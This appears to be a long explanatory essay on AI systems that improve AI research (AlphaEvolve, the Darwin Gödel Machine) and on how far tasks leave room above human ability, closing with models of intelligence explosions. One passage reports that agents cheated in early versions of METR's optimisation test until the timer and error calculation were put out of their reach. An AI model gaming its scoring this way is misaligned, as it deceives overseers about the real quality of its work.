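Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, depends much less on one agent's judgement. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. Language models propose changes, the evaluator tests them, and the best correct programs go into a database from which the models draw their next starting points. The database also keeps some variety, because a program that scores slightly worse may lead to a better one later.

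AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, so the saving is 2% on a problem that specialists had studied for more than half a century. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small program that does one heavily used calculation on a chip) used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%. Total training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve's new rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's size, but none of them greatly changes how a program reasons.

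Researchers at Google have since applied AlphaEvolve to other designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used it to improve probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. AlphaEvolve started from a simple design and closed about half of the gap in test error between it and the best possible probe. The researchers had to keep checking its progress on separate data, where improvement lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was trying to raise. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports new learning methods that beat the best earlier ones in games with hidden information.

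Similar searches have improved the training of language models. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), ten rounds of search cut the training time of a NanoGPT baseline from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The same approach raised the score of a post-training method from 48.0% to 69.4%. Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Both baselines were easy to improve on, and useful ideas tended to run out early.

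### Learning rules found by machine

A learning rule determines how a program changes with experience, so improving the rule is close to what people usually mean by redesigning a mind. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, people have almost always written these rules by hand. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that a machine found.

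One system let many agents play games while a separate network determined how each agent updated itself. The system adjusted that network so that the agents would earn more reward. The update rule it found using 57 Atari games had an average score of 13.86 on those games, where 1 is the level of a human player and the average excludes the best and worst quarters of the results. It beat every human-designed rule and also worked on games not used in the search. A second rule, found using 103 games and other environments, performed even better.

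Oh and colleagues did not tell the system what its agents should learn to predict, and found that the agents' predictions anticipated large rewards and moments when an agent was about to become less certain what to do. The system therefore did more than tune an existing rule, although people still chose the kind of network that could express a rule and the method for improving it. Simulated games also provide almost unlimited experience with a clear score, which most real work does not.

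*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* describes a 2026 system, POISE, that searches for rules for training language models on mathematics. It tried 64 variants of a standard rule, and the best raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5. On a competition exam with 30 problems, the number that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from eight (26.7%) to thirteen (43.3%). When the best of 64 variants is selected, part of its lead is usually due to luck.

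### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Useful proofs of this kind are almost impossible to find, so the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. It starts with a coding agent, a language model surrounded by ordinary code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent edits that code to produce a new version of itself, which the system tests on programming tasks. The system adds working versions to an archive and chooses which to modify next from the whole archive, instead of always using the current best.

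Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model did not change, so the whole gain came from better tools and working habits, such as editing files more precisely and comparing several attempted solutions.

This is recursive in a limited sense. A version that is better at coding should also be better at editing its own code. But the agent cannot change the model that produces its reasoning, or the procedure that chooses parents and maintains the archive.

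Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates each version partly by how well its descendants perform, since the version that solves the most tasks may not make the best improvements. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a problem. In both systems, the gains still come from changes to the code around the model.

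### Small models and automatic scores

Almost all these experiments either used models far smaller than commercial ones or didn't change the model. A change that saves 1% at 124 million parameters may save nothing at a trillion. Muon remained useful in much larger models, but the speedrun's maintainer thought most of the agents' changes would be less useful elsewhere. Contests that use small models can also miss improvements that work only in larger ones. A-EVO-Lab reports that its automated system has post-trained models of 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. There are no public human results at those sizes for comparison, so the runs show that such a system can post-train models this large, but not how well it does so.

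The experiments also need a score that a computer can calculate, and agents learn to exploit it. METR had to keep the timer and the error calculation out of its agents' reach after agents cheated in early versions of the test. Even without cheating, random variation can look like progress. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in METR's test. Suppose that all of them were equally fast and that random variation in the timing had a standard deviation of 0.3%. The best of the 650 would still appear about 0.9% faster than average, which is nearly as much as GPT-5.5's real gain. METR guarded against this by running each promising program at least 40 more times.

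Published successes are also weak evidence of how often such searches fail. The human entrants whom METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, and the official history of records does not include that time. Companies have even less reason to describe an automated search that found nothing. Prime Intellect did publish its logs, which show that it used about 10,000 training runs to gain a lead of 60 steps.

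## How much room tasks leave above the best people

Better training methods matter only if they produce minds that can do useful things better than people already do. Several writers doubt that most tasks leave much room to outperform people, however good the design.

### Arguments for a low ceiling

In March 2026 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, argued that intelligence is a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that there is a limit to how efficiently a mind can turn experience into the ability to handle new situations. He compared improving this efficiency to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly spherical. He granted that individual people are not quite at the limit, and that machines will be faster, hold more in mind at once and forget nothing. But he thought people could get most of those advantages from tools.

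Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that many real tasks have high irreducible error, which no predictor can remove, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They accept that chess is an exception. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events.

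The economics writer Noah Smith explores both arguments in an essay that Asia Times republished. He imagines talking to the mathematician Terence Tao, who would seem superhuman when discussing mathematics but only fairly smart when discussing where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody could choose lunch much better than a thoughtful person does. Smith regards the question as open.

Chollet's version is hard to test because he can attribute any machine's victory to speed or memory. The distinction also matters little here, since a redesign that gave a mind unlimited working memory would be a large improvement whatever we called it. Towell adds in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that a notebook can't replace working memory. Someone can write down 500 variables but can think about only a handful together, and 500 variables form more than 20 million groups of three.

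Towell's example is predicting the shape of a protein, which depends on how thousands of parts affect one another. According to *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Earlier researchers also had computers and could learn from much the same collection of known structures, so a better design probably explains much of the improvement.

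### A forecaster who cannot do better

Irreducible error is easiest to see in forecasting. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains the usual measure, the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

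Suppose every event in a set has a true probability of 0.7. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 each time, and scores 0.09 when the event happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 when it doesn't (0.7 squared). The expected score is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Any other forecast, q, adds (q − 0.7)² to the best possible score of 0.21. Someone who always says 0.6 scores 0.22, which is three-quarters of the way from 0.25 to 0.21. Even a far more capable mind could lower that score by only another 0.01.

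But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a new poll divides the events into two equal groups, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. A perfect forecaster who uses the poll scores 0.09 on one group and 0.25 on the other, or 0.17 on average. The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out the general rule in 1973, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts. The Brier score equals the uncertainty of the events (0.21 here), minus a term for how well the forecasts separate likely from unlikely events (0.04), plus a penalty for systematically wrong probabilities (zero here).

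If the information in the poll was already available somewhere and people had failed to notice it, then 0.21 was not the limit. We can't tell just from a human score that has stopped improving whether people have run out of information or ideas.

### Chaos

Even a world without randomness can be unpredictable. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout on which 0.506127 was rounded to 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged completely. In a chaotic system like this one, small errors grow roughly exponentially until the forecast is useless.

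If errors in the starting measurements double every two days, halving them makes the forecast good for two more days, and an extra twenty days would require measurements about a thousand times as accurate. Better reasoning can't supply those measurements. Smith points out that the difficulty is more than a shortage of data, because each further gain in foresight requires enormously more data than the last.

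Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however accurate the initial measurements. Errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storms, and then spread to the large ones. Each halving of the initial error therefore gains less time than the one before. Meteorologists came to believe that the weather on a particular day can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated from detailed simulations that even measurements ten times as accurate would add at most about five days to forecasts in the middle latitudes.

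### Perception and the ideal observer

For some laboratory tasks, psychologists can calculate the limit on performance and see how close people come. They do this with an ideal observer, a mathematical model that makes the best possible use of the information in an image or sound.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002) had people judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. If sight alone is off by 3 millimetres on average and touch alone by 4, the best combination gives sight 64% of the weight and touch 36%, and is off by 2.4. When Ernst and Banks made the image fuzzier or clearer, people shifted their reliance between sight and touch almost exactly as the best combination requires.

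Results like this encouraged the idea that perception is near-optimal in general. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018) argued against it in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*, a review of many tasks in which people fall short. For example, when one answer is more likely or pays better, people usually favour it less than they should. When they can choose how long to look, many look for too long to earn the most they could. Rahnev and Denison recommended that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and try to explain what people do, including their errors.

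People can fall far short of the best possible performance. Denis Pelli and colleagues (2003) asked people to identify faint words hidden in visual noise. An ideal observer can match the pattern of a whole word, but people had to make out each letter separately. Their efficiency was inversely proportional to word length, so they used the information in an eight-letter word half as well as in a four-letter word, even when the words were very familiar.

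Where people do reach the limit, it may be a narrow one. The formula that Ernst and Banks used takes the imprecision of the eyes and fingers as given, and a ruler would be more precise than either.

### Chess

Chess had room above the best people, though many players once thought those people were close to the top of the game, or at least beyond the reach of machines. *AI is not normal technology* reports that David Levy, a chess master, predicted in 1996 that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue by six games to none. Kasparov won 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Kasparov then promoted teams of a person and a computer, but according to *AI is not normal technology*, the person stopped contributing anything around 2013.

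The strongest chess programs now have ratings of about 3,600 on computer rating lists, which are not strictly comparable with human ratings. If the ratings were comparable, Carlsen at his peak would expect to score less than 2% of the points against them. When these programs play each other from the normal starting position, they draw almost every game, as one would expect near a ceiling. Organisers of computer championships therefore make them start from positions that favour one side. Chess may well have a bound of the kind Chollet describes, but it lies hundreds of rating points above the best people.

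Deep Blue got most of its strength from computation, examining around 200 million positions a second. Later programs get more of theirs from evaluating positions better. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, had won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero's better evaluation of each position more than made up for examining a thousandth as many, although it had needed thousands of specialised chips to learn that evaluation.

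### Geopolitical forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is now being tested. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. In 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model it tested. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year.

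By July 2026 AI systems had closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. In preliminary results, seventeen systems also ranked above superforecasters on questions that a computer generates from data series such as share prices.

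The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it has to adjust statistically because the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have been compared with a fixed set of old human predictions. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

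Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares forecasters in live competition. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of ten AI forecasters has done against ten professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Score of the AI team |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
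| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, but only six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

AI forecasters seem to have improved more through research than through insight. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks people often use judgment as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do. He also doubts the systems are near their limit, because some of their failures are as simple as being unable to open a web page.

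Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with the best people without clearly passing them. But we would see the same thing if AI were still improving and about to pass them. The next few seasons should help show whether it has levelled off or is still improving.

Forecasting scores don't show how close superforecasters are to the best possible score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that forecasters can only be compared with one another, because nobody knows how predictable the events were. If each event had an 8.9% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster would score 0.081, and superforecasters would have no room to improve. If most of the outcomes could have been foreseen from public information, superforecasters would have missed a great deal.

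The market price has mostly held as a limit on forecasting accuracy. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, tested whether any of 527 forecasters, human or AI, did better than copying the price. None did, after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 would appear to beat the price by luck at the usual 5% threshold, even if all 527 were exactly as good as the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

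Even so, market prices don't contain all knowable information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose forecasts were worse than the market's, but combining them with the market price gave better results than the price alone.

### Hurricanes and the two-week horizon

In 2018, Christopher Landsea and John Cangialosi of the US National Hurricane Center looked at decades of improvement in forecasts of hurricanes' paths. Progress seemed to be slowing, and they suggested that forecasts were near the limit of predictability or had already reached it.

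Hurricane forecasting still had room to improve. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain it says would normally take about a decade. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that DeepMind's live forecasts of storms' paths had been more accurate than the National Hurricane Center's official ones so far that year. One storm is weak evidence, but in October the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would reach the Florida Panhandle when conventional models first pointed to Louisiana, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

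DeepMind's model learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. People already had most of those records but no good way to learn so much from them. New measurements don't explain the gain, because conventional models start from much the same observations. Extra computation at the time of the forecast doesn't explain it either. Hunt (2026) notes in *Ask a Scientist* that DeepMind's model runs on a single chip, while conventional models calculate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. The new model still depends on the older approach, since physics-based models helped reconstruct the past weather it learned from.

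Smith uses the term "cloud laws" for regularities that are too complicated for anyone to state but that a machine can use. He thinks economics and turbulence may contain more of them, in which case some of what looks like chaos or chance is only complexity.

The two-week horizon is also in question, though less clearly. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) took GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model, and adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut ten-day errors by 86% on average and kept the forecasts useful for more than thirty days. Nobody could do this in advance, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. But it seems to show that a slightly more accurate picture of today's atmosphere would be enough for a good forecast well beyond two weeks.

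There are good reasons for doubt. The same adjustments reduced errors by at most 21% in a different AI model, which means many of them must have corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that an AI weather model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, the process on which Lorenz's limit depends. A model without that process would make the atmosphere seem predictable for longer than it is.

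### Difficult diagnoses

Medicine also has irreducible error, since two patients with the same symptoms and test results can have different diseases. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that largely avoided this problem. Microsoft's AI system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the reported figures were 80% and 47%.

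The journal publishes cases that doctors eventually solved, so a perfect score was possible in principle. The cases are also unusually varied, and no generalist knows every rare disease. In practice, a physician would send such a patient to a specialist. The study doesn't compare AI with the right specialist or a whole hospital team.

Breadth of knowledge probably accounts for much of the lead. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint about the same system, physicians who could not look anything up averaged 20%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% on its own and up to 85.5% inside MAI-DxO, which has the model play several doctors who debate what to do next. Most of the advantage therefore came from a general-purpose model trained on a vast amount of text, and redesigning the process around it added about seven points.

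### Mathematics

Mathematics has no irreducible error in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because whether a theorem follows from its axioms doesn't depend on chance. If people are near a limit in mathematics, it must be a limit on reasoning.

Human mathematicians were evidently far from the ceiling in their field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November using internal Claude models.

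Brute force cannot explain most of this. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's release of October 2026, which contained results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems the company had given its model. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a machine that merely searched faster than people should be best at finding. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, or very roughly one to twenty million tokens. A person talking full time at a normal speed would take between two weeks and ten months to say that much. Mathematicians had spent far longer than that on many of the problems. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the model used about 32 hours of computing per result.

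Knowledge from across mathematics seems to have helped a great deal. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes his trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used it in solutions to two problems that, he writes, "could not be farther apart". Leech and colleagues report that a paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function described its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Few people know both methods in such a combination, but training on most of the published literature exposes a model to nearly all such methods. Knowledge alone was not enough, though, since earlier models were trained on much the same papers and could not combine methods this way.

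The practical value of these results is less clear. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results in October, though he expects some to follow once people understand the new ideas.

### No single scale

AI is now far ahead of people at chess and open problems, level with them at forecasting, and behind them at many ordinary physical tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no natural way to rank minds with such different strengths and weaknesses. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and they think any weighting of all the possible goals and environments would be arbitrary. They call AI a "strange intelligence", one that can combine superhuman insight with errors that hardly any person would make.

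Whether a person or a machine scores higher overall can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a person scores 60 on mathematics and 80 on housework, and a robot scores 90 and 40. With equal weights the person averages 70 and the robot 65, but if mathematics counts double, the robot averages about 73 and the person about 67.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go too far in suggesting that different mental skills are poorly correlated even among people, since scores on different kinds of mental test have correlated positively for over a century. But those scores come from one species, and the correlation may not hold for machines. *AI is not normal technology* replies that minds can be ranked even if they have many dimensions, since people are smarter than mice. This argument works when one mind is better at nearly everything that matters, but that is not yet true of either people or AI.

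If intelligence has no single scale, people may be near the limit on some tasks and far from it on others. Chollet's comparison with a ball would then hold only for some tasks, and the tests above suggest that this is the case. People combine sight and touch about as well as their senses allow, but they are nowhere near the limit in chess or mathematics.

### When small gains matter

Contests magnify small advantages, so a gain can be valuable even where there is little room to improve. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that an excellent forecaster could beat the price in a busy prediction market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score. Suppose the price implies a probability of 0.6 and the true probability is 0.7, an expected Brier score difference of 0.01. A trader who knows this pays 60 cents for a contract worth 70 cents on average, a return of 17% before fees. As with competing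 delivery companies, most of that gain comes from other traders' losses.

In cumulative work, one person can gain without another losing. Suppose a project requires twenty decisions in a row and fails if any of them is wrong. Someone who is right 90% of the time will complete 12% of such projects, and someone who is right 95% of the time will complete 36%, so a small improvement on each decision triples the output. djbinder makes the related point that a theorem stays proved and others can build on it, whereas a stronger chess or Go program leaves nothing comparable behind.

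The same calculation also shows how irreducible error can limit success on long projects. If chance alone ruins one decision in ten, nobody can complete more than 12% of the projects without a way to notice mistakes and try again. How much a better mind gains then depends on how soon it discovers its mistakes. Mukunda (2026) observes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that AI has done best in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where feedback is quick and clear. Cancer treatments must be tested in living bodies, which take years to respond. Better reasoning could pick more promising treatments to test, but it would not make patients respond faster.

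## What each further improvement costs

Progress on a task can be slow even when there is plenty of room above human ability, because each improvement may take more work than the one before. The history of computer chips shows that the work needed for each improvement can rise for decades while the limit is still far away, although people often take such a rise as a sign that the limit is near.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measured research productivity, or progress per unit of research effort. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Bloom et al. found that it fell eighteenfold in chip research between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity still doubled about every two years, because companies spent far more on research. Over the whole period, that made about 21 doublings, or a factor of two million. The rising cost of each doubling did not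 mean that chips were near their limit. That cost was already rising in 1990, and capacity still grew another four-thousandfold by 2014.

Thorstad gives similar figures for other fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first.

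Improvements can also stay easy to find until they reach a limit, as they did for the maximum subarray problem. How hard the latest improvement was to find is therefore weak evidence of how many remain. That difficulty matters much more for whether a self-improving AI's progress will speed up or slow down.

### Chalmers's thesis and Thorstad's doubts

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the assumption behind an intelligence explosion, which he called the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence will have grown a thousandfold after 73 generations. But if each gain is only half the size of the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence never gets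 more than 22% above where it started.

Chalmers supported the thesis partly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in ability was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad rightly objects that this shows, at most, that extra ability brought large gains at one level of intelligence, whereas the thesis has to hold while intelligence grows by orders of magnitude. Turing also worked when hardly anyone had thought about computers, so his success partly reflects how many easy discoveries were left.

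Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting that intelligence will grow explosively. The first is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and the second is that good ideas become harder to find. Third, one slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the other steps become. Fourth, resources and the laws of physics limit what anyone can build. Fifth, performance tends to improve much more slowly than the underlying hardware. Computing power that doubles every two years grows by a factor of about 33 million in fifty years, and Thorstad asks in what sense AI could have become 33 million times as intelligent.

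Cunningham and colleagues show how a slow step could turn an explosion into a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose half the cost of training a model goes to a calculation that AI cannot improve. Making the other half ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and even making it free would cut the total by only 50%. Progress looks rapid at first and then stalls, unless AI also learns to improve the remaining half.

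Thorstad also warns against assuming that accelerating growth will continue. A famous 1960 model implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth had been accelerating for a long time, but then it slowed, and there are now about eight billion people.

These are good reasons to reject a confident prediction of unlimited growth, but they do not show that an AI improving itself would slow down from the start. That depends on whether research input grows fast enough to keep up as new ideas get harder to find.

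### When growth outruns rising costs

Chip companies covered the rising cost of better chips by paying for more research. AI that does AI research has another source of labour, because each improvement in software lets the same computers do more work. Davidson and Houlden put this into a standard model of economic growth. The model starts when AI can do all the research at an AI company, and it holds computation fixed. With their median values, and leaving out constants, it is:

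growth rate of software = (research input)^0.6 ÷ (level of software)^0.25

research input = (AI labour)^0.5 × (computation for experiments)^0.5

The exponent of 0.6 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the value of 0.25 reflects ideas becoming harder to find as software improves. Labour and experiments each have an exponent of 0.5 because they matter equally. AI labour rises in proportion to the level of software, which counts as doubled when the improvement is as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI.

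When software doubles, new ideas become harder to find, which slows its growth by a factor of 2^0.25, or 1.19. But AI labour also doubles, which speeds growth by a factor of 2^(0.5 × 0.6), or 1.23. Together, these effects make the next doubling take 0.97 times as long as the last one.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The exponent p measures how much extra labour speeds up research at any one moment, and is 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6). The returns to research, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. With the exponents above, r is 0.3 ÷ 0.25, or 1.2. Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows if it is below one.

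The table below shows how long twenty doublings (a millionfold improvement) would take if the first took one month, p were 0.3 and r stayed constant.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.37 | 116 years |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 23 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 15 months |
| 3.6 | 0.86 | 7 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but r can still be high, as it was for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, chip research effort doubled about four times and chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so r was about five. If chips had designed chips, and twice the capacity had done twice the design work, progress would have accelerated even though research productivity fell eighteenfold.

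### Where the value of r comes from

Nobody has observed AI doing all of its own research, so Davidson and Houlden start from research done by people. Epoch AI's data on image-recognition programs suggest that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments to this figure.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
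| Starting value from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their initial training | 4.0 |
| Computation for experiments no longer grows | 3.0 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to find easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, the value of r that separates acceleration from slowdown. The first adjustment doubles r. Small experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden gave more weight to the experiments and settled on 2. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, r would have been 1.0.

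They allow for this uncertainty with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of the median to three times the median. On their assumptions, r has only about a 60% chance of being above one, and the table shows how much depends on whether it is.

In their model, even if r starts at 1.2, it falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling, which they put 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. With every setting at its median, r drops below one after about seven doublings, when progress is only about 16% faster than at the start.

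Most of the speed in their forecast therefore comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. They assume this makes software progress two to 32 times as fast, with a median of eight. The assumption rests on a few small surveys of researchers and some rough calculations. Most of these gave a speed-up of 10 to 28 times, which Davidson and Houlden reduced because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements. At the median settings, software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with four times a year at the recent rate. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. That would be dramatic, but far short of the endless acceleration that Thorstad argues against.

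Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models of this type describe an explosion of efficiency rather than intelligence. They measure how much work AI can do, and count a more able researcher as some number of ordinary ones. He thinks their result may be a lower bound, because an AI could also choose to make itself more intelligent.

Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Growth could reach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed to go once around the loop shrank towards zero. If training a new model always took a month, even enormous improvements in each generation would not be enough. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which some of each software gain goes towards shortening training, and their results hardly changed. But their forecast covers only a limited period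 of growth, during which training times would not need to shrink to almost nothing.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a 15% rise in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They based this on two estimates. Research input and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so efficiency seems to rise in proportion to research (an r of about one). Models also gain about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, so each point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. A model that scores one point higher therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15% for the next point to arrive as quickly. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to meet the threshold.

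Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the actual effect, 9% per point, is much rougher. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Engineers at the company later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If those 16 points produced the whole gain, each point added 9%, since 1.09^16 is about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the effect of each point is growing, because GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did.

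The conclusion depends strongly on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold improvement a year, while Epoch AI's best guess for all kinds of training is tenfold. With tenfold progress from the same research input, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is less than 9%. The calculation shows what one would need to measure, but it cannot yet establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

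Ramez Naam, who earlier argued that the difficulty of designing minds would hold back self-improvement, is much more pessimistic about the loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and colleagues belong, to conclude that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That is much larger than the gap between 9% and 15%, which is less than a factor of two. If the loop were five times too weak, each point on the index would add only 3% to research productivity.

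One can get such a figure by accounting for what research needs besides staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that share reflects how much staff contribute, making them four times as productive multiplies total research input by only 4^(1/3), or 1.6. Spread over 16 points, that is 3% a point. Naam's pessimism is therefore reasonable if experiments and computation limit research as much as their share of spending suggests, but excessive if AI also helps researchers get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments.

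### Efficiency and capability

Measuring research productivity with a single number may miss an important difference between two kinds of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, observes that in the usual models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computation.

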